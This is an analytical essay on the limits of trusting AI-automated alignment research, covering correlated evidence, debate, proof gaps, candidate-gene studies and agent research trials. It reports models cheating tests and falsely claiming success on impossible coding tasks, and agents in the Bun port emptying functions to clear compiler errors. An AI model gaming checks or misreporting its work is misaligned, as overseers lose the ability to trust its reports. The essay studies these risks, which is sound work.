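Output-level failure is a kind of false acceptance, and better checks on each study would reduce it. Bowkis and colleagues expect those checks to become harder. Training rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a test of scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to the model being tested. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reports success in 29% of samples, according to their developers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

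Aggregation-level failure is a more direct challenge to the trust premise, because it remains even when a perfect reviewer has checked every study.

### Ten favorable studies

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is unsafe and commissions ten studies. Each study comes out favorable with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is unsafe. All ten are favorable. If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds that the model is safe, because 0.8 is twice 0.4. Together they multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, so the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

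Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, and that there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, an unsafe model passes as often as a safe one, so each study is favorable with probability 0.8 either way. Then

P(ten favorable | safe) = 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

P(ten favorable | unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.4^10 + 0.1 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.0108

Since the developer began at 50%, the chance that the model is unsafe is 0.0108 / (0.0108 + 0.107), or about 9%, which is more than ninety times the earlier figure.

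Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false and the studies cannot distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Ten favorable results are about twice as probable in that case as they are if the assumption is true, so they raise the chance that it is false from 10% to about 18%. If it is false, the risk is back at 50%, so this possibility contributes half of 18%, or about 9%, to the total.

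A careful assessor might allow for the 10% doubt about each study but treat the ten doubts as unrelated. The table gives the chance that the model is unsafe in each case.

| Number of favorable studies | Assumption certainly true | Separate assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being false | One shared assumption with a 10% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
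| 10 | 0.1% | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

The last two columns have the same value after one study, so a reviewer who reads only that study cannot tell which column applies, however carefully she reads. She would be right to accept the study in either case. But after ten studies, the columns differ by a factor of more than 30.

More studies that share the assumption barely help. An eleventh favorable one lowers the chance from 9.16% to 9.13%, and no number of them would bring it below about 9.1%. An equally good study that does not depend on the assumption would lower it to 4.8%. Testing the assumption itself would be better still, because confirming it would lower the chance to 0.1%.

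These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how badly the studies fail when the assumption is false. If an unsafe model then passed each study with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, ten favorable results would leave a chance of only about 0.65%. This is more than six times the figure for independent studies, but most developers would find it much less alarming than 9%.

### Where the correlation comes from

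Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated uncertainty to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share blind spots, and agents that learned from the same reward signal inherit its biases. Reviewers also share biases. The research process adds shared methods, concepts and assumptions. In the paper's example, ten studies all rely on the persona selection model, a recent theory of why AI assistants behave like people.

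Some connections are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique to examine a model's internal workings. Others are hard to find even for someone who compares every pair of papers. Suppose two studies are each wrong with probability one half, independently of each other, and a third is wrong whenever exactly one of those two is wrong. Any two of the three studies are then independent, but a majority of the three is wrong 75% of the time, compared with 50% if all three were fully independent. Ten papers have 45 pairs to compare, but 1,013 groups of two or more.

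The connections can also change suddenly. Many studies might reasonably rely on the assumption that an agent cannot deliberately influence its own training. If Agent N+1 learns to do that, all of those studies fail at once, although nothing in them has changed.

An assessor could avoid some of this by relying on a few key papers, and if a single experiment settled the question, there would be no results to combine. But if an agent chooses the papers, the developers have to trust its judgment about which ones matter. Human research has correlated errors too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' shared weights and training make the problem worse, but they don't measure by how much. A developer could use models from several companies, though those models are trained on much of the same text.

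### Why debate and amplification do not solve this

One of the paper's four authors is Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate jointly with Christiano and Amodei. He and his co-authors conclude that the existing versions of debate and amplification are unsuitable for an overall safety assessment.

Those methods need a rule that turns the answers to the parts into an answer to the whole. Ordinary debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, so the rule is that the conclusion follows if the parts are true. For the claim that a majority of studies found a drug effective, the rule is to count the studies that did. In a safety assessment, each subtask returns a probability, such as the chance that Agent N+1 answers a certain kind of question honestly. The rule must then account for how likely the answers are to be wrong together, which no single answer shows. The conclusion can therefore be wrong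 even if every subclaim is true, whereas the obfuscated arguments that defeated plain debate contained at least one false subclaim.

The person at the top of an amplification tree could also ask whether the ten studies share an assumption and how likely it is to be false. If she gets a good answer, the calculation above gives her the right estimate. So these methods can probably handle a correlation that somebody has already identified. But she has to think of the question herself, just as the reviewer had to think of the slow bank.

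Some subtasks also remain fuzzy. One might be to judge how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model is to Agent N+1. Experts could disagree about this, but the protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting a task is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

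### A missing piece in a proof

Research can also reach an unsupported conclusion because one of the results it depends on does not exist. This happened in mathematics, the field where combining results should be safest.

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists them all. According to the blog post *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018), mathematicians announced the theorem in 1983, with a proof spread over tens of thousands of journal pages. Each part of the proof covered some of the possible kinds of group, and the parts prove the theorem only if together they cover every kind.

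The proof for one kind, the quasithin groups, was incomplete. The mathematician Geoff Mason announced around 1980 that he had dealt with them, but he never published the work. *Quasithin Groups* (Aschbacher, 1998) describes how his large manuscript circulated slowly, section by section, among a few people, who did not realize until the 1990s that it was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher, a leader of the classification effort, had written a continuation from where it stopped, but lemmas appeared to be missing from the earlier part as well. Mason had moved on to another subject and had no interest in finishing. Another 1998 paper titled *Quasithin Groups* dates the start of a new proof to January 1996. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published that proof in 2004.

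Referees could have checked every published paper without finding this gap, because they review only the papers that are submitted. The mistake was believing that the existing papers covered all the cases. Lean would have exposed the gap, since it reports when a theorem depends on an unproved statement. A safety assessment lacks this protection because nobody has a complete list of the questions it must answer.

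Mathematicians had been using the theorem all along. In a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher writes that virtually none of the major problems in finite group theory from before 1980 were still open. Many of the solutions relied on the list. If the quasithin case had contained an unknown group, many of those results would have come into doubt together, much like ten studies that share an assumption.

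The repair left the list unchanged, so the mathematicians' confidence turned out to be justified, but it could have been misplaced. *The Classification* tells of a group theorist who assumed only something true about the Rudvalis group and still "disproved" its existence, although the group does exist. It also reports the worry that somebody may have ruled out another real group in the same way because he didn't strongly expect it to exist. People are less likely to look for a mistake in a proof whose conclusion they already believe. When many authors share that belief, their errors will tend to favor the same conclusion.

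Aschbacher (2005), in *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, observes that nobody can write out a very long and complicated argument without error, and asks whether such a "proof" is really a proof. One response is to prove the theorem again by other methods. Solomon (2018), in *Afterword to the Article "A Brief History of the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups"*, describes several projects that, if they all succeed, will provide two substantially different treatments of most of the classification proof. He justifies the duplication by pointing out how many results depend on the theorem. Two proofs by different methods are less likely to share a gap. For the same reason, one study that avoids a doubtful assumption is more useful than ten that rely on it.

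### The record of ordinary science

Scientists routinely combine imperfect studies and often reach the right answer. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research was one of the models for the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticize, and he bases a good part of his optimism on this record. He distinguishes kinds of research by how people can evaluate them. In fields such as physics and biology, people have to judge whether an experiment was informative and whether an interpretation fits the other data. He argues that they have done this fairly well because experiments and formal methods give them feedback. In philosophy or futurism, people can do little more than think and argue, and their record is weaker.

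Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science, so people should be reasonably able to evaluate it when AI agents do it. He adds that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem, because it would also hold back automated research in medicine and other fields. But he concedes that producing a safety case is at least partly conceptual work, since somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He doubts this step requires so much new conceptual work that people would need a lot of help from AI.

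Carlsmith's argument is a better reply to output-level failure than to aggregation-level failure. He and Bowkis and colleagues agree about where the difficulty in aggregation lies and disagree mainly about how large it is, which there is little evidence to settle. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well agents predict groups of correlated events, which would roughly measure the skill an assessor needs. Running such tests is also the kind of empirical work that Carlsmith expects agents to do well.

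Bowkis and colleagues accept that science corrects itself. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, but they abandoned this belief after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Self-correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields such as psychology. It also took decades in the case of the aether, and about 20 years passed between the announcement of the classification and the repair of its proof. The wrong belief about the aether could do little harm in the meantime.

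An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to release a misaligned agent before anyone finds the mistake, which Bowkis and colleagues argue could be catastrophic. The agent would also help produce the next assessment. Their argument is persuasive only where the harm is sudden and hard to reverse. A developer who releases a model to a few customers and watches it closely can correct many ordinary faults, as the payments company can refund a double charge. Gradual release reveals much less about an agent that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage, which is the kind of agent the assessment is supposed to rule out.

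### Mapping the evidence or reducing it

If the connections between studies cause the trouble, an assessor can try to write them down in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain facts affect which others, with probabilities attached to each fact. John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield proposed using such networks to map connections between pieces of evidence as part of Assurance 2.0, a method for safety arguments. For the ten studies, the network would have one node for whether the model is unsafe, one for whether the shared assumption is false, and one for each study, with arrows from the first two nodes to every study. A table of every combination of these twelve facts would need 4,095 probabilities, but the network needs only 42.

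The network gives the right answer of 9% if somebody has included the node for the assumption, but its answer depends heavily on the probability attached to that node. If the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the assumption is false, the network gives a 1.1% chance that the model is unsafe. If the assessor thinks the chance is 20%, the network gives 16.7%. The ten studies hardly affect the difference, which comes from one number that the assessor may have guessed. The network is still useful because it shows which number deserves more investigation.

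A record of what each study relies on would help. In an online discussion of a summary of the paper, one participant described a prototype that shows which assumptions and datasets studies share, so that a flaw in one dataset casts doubt on every study that used it. The participant had not yet found a version useful enough to replace their usual way of working.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose reducing the amount of evidence, which they call compactification. Periodically, an agent would produce a few new pieces of research designed to capture what a large body of papers had found. A separate agent would read only the new pieces and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, with better predictions earning a higher score. People could then check a handful of studies instead of thousands, and would have fewer correlations to model.

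However, the scoring rewards agreement with the original papers, including their mistakes. If ten papers all conclude that a model is safe because they share a false assumption, a good compactification will lead the second agent to predict the same conclusion, and leaving the assumption out won't lower its score. The summaries of novels had a similar problem with details that seemed unimportant. Compactification would help more if the new studies also had to test the assumptions behind the old ones. Bowkis and colleagues present compactification as an idea for future research and have not tested it.

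### Readers' objections

Several readers of the summary objected to the paper's picture of research. One thought that the paper treats science as repeated work on a fixed set of evaluations, and says too little about how researchers formulate problems or come to see old results in a new way. This reader pointed out that before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced bundles of loans with a formula that accounted for correlation, but they had estimated the correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen. Better aggregation would probably not have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question the period itself. A Bayesian network has the same limitation, since it can only combine the possibilities its builders included. The objection supports the paper's pessimism about the plan but casts doubt on the idea that better aggregation methods would be enough. Bowkis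 and colleagues do list steering research among the tasks that are hard to supervise, though they say little about it.

Another reader asked whether the paper had chosen too modest a plan. Many people who want to automate alignment research hope that agents will build a new theory from scratch, rather than run safety tests on the next model. A theory might make aggregation easier, since one strong argument can replace many weak pieces of evidence. But people would still have to decide whether the theory was right and whether it applied to the agent in question, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents may offer arguments that people cannot follow.

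An engineer who works on verifying physical AI systems thought one part of the problem is easier than the paper suggests. Engineers can measure which situations their tests have covered, and they have established ways to look for situations they missed. The engineer acknowledged that these methods don't address correlated evidence.

The most serious challenge came from a reader who expects people to distrust AI-generated research from the start. People would know that some of it is bad but not which parts, so it would change their minds less. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view, the main problem is that the research accomplishes less than its volume suggests, and overconfidence is a smaller danger.

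An assessor who discounts each study separately can still become far too confident as studies accumulate. Suppose she lets each of ten favorable studies multiply the odds of safety by 1.26 instead of 2. She estimates the risk at about 9%, which is correct for ten studies with a shared assumption. If agents then produce 90 more favorable studies of the same kind, the same discount lowers her estimate to about one in eleven billion, while the correct answer is still about 9%. To avoid this, she would have to limit how much the whole body of research can change her estimate, however many papers it contains. The right limit depends on how likely the shared assumption is to be false.

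## Decisions about direction

A direction-setting decision is a choice of which problem to work on, which approach to pursue or when to stop. The payments company made one when it built a service instead of renting one. If the question chosen before the first study began was one nobody needed to ask, an assessor can combine her evidence perfectly and still produce an answer nobody needs. Direction, like architecture, is hard to reverse once other work depends on it, but it concerns whether to build a system rather than how to divide it.

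### Why passing tests do not justify the choice

Suppose the payments service earns the company 400,000 euros a year after costs, and every test passes. Whether building it was a good decision depends on what else the same people could have done. If they could have rented a service and built a product earning 600,000 euros a year, the decision costs the company 200,000 euros a year. Writing V(a) for the value of the chosen option and V(b) for the value of the best alternative, the decision was good if

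V(a) − V(b) ≥ 0.

Tests of the service bear only on V(a). The company never tried b, so it has no direct evidence about V(b).

The evidence about V(a) also comes late. A refund test takes a second, but the company may need years to learn what the service earns. By then, other things will have changed. If sales have doubled, the reason might be the payments service, a new sales director or the collapse of a competitor.

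This makes it slow to find out who chooses well, whereas a programmer can find out whether a refund function returns 20 by running it once. Suppose good managers pick projects that succeed 60% of the time, poor ones pick projects that succeed 40% of the time, and a new manager is equally likely to be either. Each success multiplies the odds that she is good by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. After six successes and four failures, the odds are 1.5² to 1, so the chance that she is good is only 69%. For that chance to pass 95%, she needs eight more successes than failures, which would take a good manager about 40 projects on average.

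A wrong direction is also different from a wrong result or a wrong specification. If a ticket specifies a balance of 20 and the code returns 21, the result is wrong and a test will find it. If an agent follows a ticket to repeat a charge after five seconds, the result is right but the specification is wrong, because the company never wanted to charge anyone twice. A reviewer can find that mistake by comparing the ticket with what the company wanted. Even if all the tickets and code are right, the company might have done better to rent the software instead of building it. Comparing the code, the tickets and the company's wishes will not show this, because the evidence lies in an option the company did not take.

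### Candidate genes for depression

Research on the genetics of depression relied on candidate-gene studies for decades before a large test of the premise behind them. In these studies, researchers pick a gene that might affect mood and check whether a particular variant of it is more common in people with depression. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2013 review, reports that a search for articles on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 hits and that researchers had tested almost 200 genes.

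Few groups agreed, so researchers pooled the studies of each gene in meta-analyses. Seven of the 26 genes in the review's table had a statistically significant link to depression, meaning one that would appear less than 5% of the time if the gene had no effect. The table includes five meta-analyses of the same variant of the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that moves a signaling chemical back into nerve cells. Three of the five found a significant link. The estimated increase in the odds of depression ranged from 5% to 20%.

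All this work assumed that researchers could guess which genes mattered and that those genes had effects large enough to detect in the available samples. Neither a study of one gene nor a meta-analysis of such studies could test those assumptions.

In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019), Border and colleagues tested whether depression is linked to the 18 genes that researchers had studied for it at least ten times. They registered their analyses in advance and used samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They used several definitions of depression, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity and repeated episodes. They also looked for variants that matter only in combination with hardship, such as childhood abuse or poverty. They found no clear evidence for any of these effects, and they showed that errors in measuring depression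 were unlikely to explain this result.

They also compared the 18 candidate genes with the rest. If researchers' knowledge of biology had helped them choose, the candidates should have had stronger links to depression than the others. As a set, their links were no stronger. This comes close to measuring V(a) − V(b), because it compares the genes the field chose with those it passed over.

Border and colleagues conclude that the many reported links are likely to be false positives. A field can produce many of these even if referees miss no errors. If 1,500 studies each test one gene that has no effect, about 75 will find a significant link by chance. If each study examines five independent outcomes, its chance of finding at least one link is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and about 340 studies will find one. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, similarly describes older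 studies of genes and environment as having modest samples and flexible choices of analysis.

Those false positives were wrong results, and a larger sample could have exposed each one separately. The wrong direction was picking genes by hand, which would have been a poor use of money even if every study had correctly reported no effect. The studies were also correlated evidence because they all relied on one premise, like the ten safety studies that shared an assumption.

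The field learned this because some researchers ran genome-wide studies instead, which test variants across all the genes without guessing in advance. According to the 2026 review, these studies have linked dozens to hundreds of places in the genome to depression, each with a very small effect. Few people could have known this at the outset, and the early candidates were biologically plausible, so starting with them may have been reasonable. Continuing is harder to defend, since by 2013 there were 1,500 articles and little agreement. Even after the 2019 paper, *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* reported another candidate-gene study. It found minuscule effects and cited both its own results and Border's in support of moving to genome-wide methods.

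### Agents with an open question

AI agents now make choices of this kind, and researchers have begun to test how well they do it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days on each question, with $3,000 of model usage, rented processors and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

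The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts, but did none of the engineering for the research. The researchers gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

Many of the problems concerned the direction of the research. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the detector project, the agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist, although it had 110 hours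 left. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents did have a check on the whole paper. A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished document, reviewed each draft like a conference referee and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, though it listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could learn from a rejection that the paper was not good enough, but not whether to revive an abandoned idea or look for a new one. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, and one agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

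Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to deliver a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the core team are publicly skeptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. To test whether the agent software was the cause of the poor results, the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent used a real dataset, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes to the data, but it used its whole budget in just over two days and again produced nothing new. Newer models may do better. The co-authors also disagree about whether the agents failed because of poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck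 on an early conclusion.

### Agents with a measurable target

The same model did much better when it had a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes work from an Anthropic fellowship program in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train smaller models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence). An agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, averaged over three to five public tests. The averaging gave no credit unless results improved on every test.

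The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on tests the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

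Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents need people to set the direction. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But "direction" here meant a training method, and people had already chosen the ten failures, the tests and the definition of success. Agents given a researcher's idea could also drop it after a fair try, which made the two groups more alike.

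Some of those human choices mattered a great deal. When an agent optimized a single test instead of several, its improvements did not carry over to new tests. The best methods also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100 in five of them. Chen and colleagues had a rule for rejecting methods that damaged other abilities, but their samples were so small that the rule would usually have caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The agents were pursuing the target they were given, and a person still has to decide whether reducing deception is worth making the models worse at following instructions.

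Together with the shadow evaluations, this supports the premise that AI does best on checkable work, though the two studies also differ in their tasks, software and graders, not only in whether the agent had a score. An agent's habits may matter less when it has a score. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed followed the same published technique, which did no harm because the scores confirmed that the technique worked. The agents with open questions also settled early, but they had no such confirmation.

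### What the companies report about themselves

The other figures on AI and direction come from the companies that build the systems, and nobody outside those companies has verified them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says large gaps remain in Claude's judgment in choosing goals. It describes people's remaining advantage as research judgment, which includes picking worthwhile problems, knowing which findings are reliable and recognizing when to abandon an approach.

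To measure progress, Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in which the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

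These are choices of a next step, such as which possible cause of a crash to investigate, not of what to research. Anthropic points out that it picked moments when the person had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both rates apply to the April model, it would beat its human colleagues more often than not only if over two-thirds of their moves were detours. The judge also had to guess where the model's suggestion would have led, because only the researcher's step had been taken.

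In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate its work on a scale developed by the research organization Epoch AI. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, so the person who writes the prompt has usually set the direction. At the top level of the scale, the AI would also identify the problem and decide what work it required. Anthropic says Claude has not reached that level in anything the company measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, posted the same month, likewise states that people still set the company's research priorities.

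Anthropic argues that this may not hold AI back much. It sees most progress in AI as incremental and estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If the share were 5% and agents did the other 95% instantly, research would go 20 times as fast. But direction matters more than its share of the hours. If researchers had studied candidate genes for depression 20 times as fast, they would have published 30,000 articles instead of 1,500 and understood the causes of depression no better.

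Leaving direction to people also assumes that they will stay good at choosing it. Lotz and Wenzel cite a warning by the mathematician Terence Tao that AI flattens a field's "difficulty profile". A researcher who can hand any question to a machine may lose the sense of which questions are hard and which are promising. Nobody has yet measured this loss.

### Forecasts, pilots and backtests

Optimists can reply that people already check decisions about direction, and that AI could make this cheaper. A company could ask for forecasts before it commits to a project, run a small pilot study, or test a decision-maker on past projects whose outcomes are known.

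Kirgis and colleagues collected forecasts from twelve collaborators before sharing any results. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper the original authors would at least weakly accept. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but of the eleven who answered another question, nine wrongly expected technical errors that the agents could not resolve. So the forecasts were informative but far from reliable. Forecasts can also be checked only for the option people choose. If the payments company's staff estimate the cost of building and of renting, and the company builds, nobody will learn whether the estimate for renting was right. Over many projects, though, the company can still learn whose estimates to trust.

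A pilot helps only if it is large enough to detect an approach that works. Suppose each of six approaches independently has a 20% chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 74%. An agent tries each in a pilot that detects a working approach 40% of the time and wrongly approves a useless one 5% of the time. If all six pilots fail, the chance that at least one approach works is still about 59%, so an agent that gives up is probably making a mistake. If the pilots detect a working approach 90% of the time, that chance falls to about 14%. The agents in the shadow evaluations ruled out too much on the basis of small experiments. The candidate-gene researchers had the opposite problem, because their small studies kept producing encouraging results.

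Cheap agents also let a team try the alternative. In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, so a 48-hour run cost less than $200. At that price, they could compare 30 human directions with 30 of the agents' own, which few research groups could afford to do with human staff. The payments company could have agents build a rough service in a week while it tries a rented one. Trying both works well when each option soon produces something the company can measure, but less well when the options differ in how well the service will work after five years.

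Backtests avoid the wait by using finished projects. The shadow evaluations are an example, since researchers had already spent months on the same questions, and Anthropic's 129 moments come closest to a backtest of smaller decisions. A backtest is only fair if the model has no information about how the project turned out. An AI system asked today whether to fund candidate-gene studies was probably trained on reports that they failed, which is why Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers. But those papers came from projects that people had completed and submitted. Testing whether an agent can tell when to stop would require records of abandoned projects, which few people write up. Grading also took experts days, which is why the study covered only two papers.

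### Outcomes that are unsafe to observe

Pilots and backtests depend on eventually seeing how a choice turned out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin's note for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, concerns questions where finding out that way would be too dangerous. The more directly people test something, the more they learn and the more harm they risk. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but a patient may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not hold for patients.

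Griffin argues that research on making AI more capable has fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. Good ideas are hard to recognize in advance, but they eventually raise a benchmark score or a company's profits, and bad ones mostly cost money. Alignment research may have nothing comparable, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and adjust the method. Griffin also doubts that it would be wise to reward agents for research that looks good to human evaluators. If this difference in feedback persists, automated capabilities research could outpace automated alignment research, even if alignment is solvable.

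Griffin says that little of this is new, and that much depends on whether people can find alignment tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback. Chen and colleagues describe some tasks of this kind. Their agents received a score within hours, nobody was in danger, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But they describe the tests as proxies for how models behave in real use, and they did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Their agents also had no score to improve for failures too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test.

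Doctors partly escape Griffin's dilemma by starting with small doses, which usually give them some information about the effects of larger ones. Developers can likewise study weak models before strong ones. This works less well for a failure that appears only once a model is capable enough to cause serious harm. Developers would then have only forecasts and indirect tests when deciding whether to rely on the same alignment method for a much more powerful model, and they could not safely check the most important forecast against the outcome.

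## Checking the whole directly

Once the agents have finished, the payments company can check the whole service directly instead of relying on 200 separate test results. It can run the service, prove properties of it, write out the case for its safety, or have someone read its code. If one of these methods works and the company can afford it, the trust premise matters much less.

### A test suite older than the code

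The best evidence for this reply comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its engineers had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers free memory by hand, and they kept having to fix crashes and leaks caused by freeing memory too early, twice or not at all. The Rust compiler catches many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that in May 2026, agents running a Claude model translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and directed the agents, estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year. He is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model.

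Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. Agents then translated 1,448 files, and two other agents compared each translation with the original. By then every line had been through a per-step check and a round of fixes, but according to Sumner none of it worked. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents cleared their errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones, until Sumner tightened the reviewers' instructions. Once the program compiled and started, the agents ran Bun's test suite and repaired whatever failed. Two days after the first run on the team's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

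The suite was a good check because it existed before the port, so the translating agents could not build their own misunderstandings into it. Its tests are written in TypeScript and use Bun from the outside, as a customer's program would, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux they make nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after the suite had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were running. The agents could also settle most questions about what Bun ought to do by consulting the old program. A company building a new payments service has no existing suite or old program to check against.

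The port cost around $165,000 in model usage, not counting the test suite, which the team had built up as Bun grew. For anyone starting without a suite, building one would probably cost more than the model usage.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, code inside a Zig assertion runs in every version of the program, but the Rust form that the agents used is removed from the version that users receive. One of these assertions contained the call that added a file to the list Bun uses to refresh a web page while someone edits it, so the refresh worked in developers' own builds but sometimes broke in the released version. In another case, the agents set the size of a storage block to a placeholder of 64 instead of 2,048 and left a comment about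 correcting it later. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Evidently no test reached the new limit, but real projects did.

The suite had also missed faults in the old program. The team had been running it on every change, yet Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. One bug leaked about 3 MB each time a program asked Bun to bundle a project. After 2,000 builds, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. Passing the suite was therefore good evidence that the new Bun behaved like the old one, but weaker evidence that either was correct.

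Tests written by outsiders can reveal gaps that a team's own tests share with its code. Bun aims to replace Node.js, whose developers maintain their own tests. In *Bun 1.4*, jarred, ciro and colleagues (2026) announced the first official release in Rust on 20 August. That release passed 1,517 more of Node's tests than the previous main version. But Bun's developers also report that it passes only 22 of the 110 test files for Node's debugging interface and 28 of the 81 for its test runner. According to *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), the next release fixed 202 issues two weeks later. That total includes missing features and bugs of any age, so it is a poor measure of how much the port broke.

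### Tests that share the code's omissions

Agents can write an end-to-end test suite themselves, but it may omit whatever the code omits. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten standard Linux programs. The agents worked from the published manuals and could not see or run the originals. One agent turned the manual into a checklist of features and wrote tests from it. Others designed the program, wrote it and audited it against the manual, and the cycle repeated until an auditor accepted the result.

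One of the ten was make, which reads a file of rules and runs the commands needed to build software. The agents' version passed all their own tests and went through more than 20 audits, but it could still build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this when they tried to build real software with it, including the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and 16 other packages. The failures pointed to many missing or half-finished features, which took about another week to fix.

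The tests missed these gaps partly because many of them were shallow. In less, a program for paging through text, the agents' code accepted and stored eleven command-line options but never used them. Four audits missed this, as did a suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, since a test may check only that the program accepts an option. Independent tests can miss gaps too. The agents' version of the search program grep lacked a documented option, and four audits, the agents' tests and the original project's tests all failed to reveal it.

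Building the Linux kernel worked as a check because people wrote the kernel without knowing about the agents' make, and the build either finishes or stops with an error. The check also takes little work, since the software already exists. But it doesn't test features that none of the packages use.

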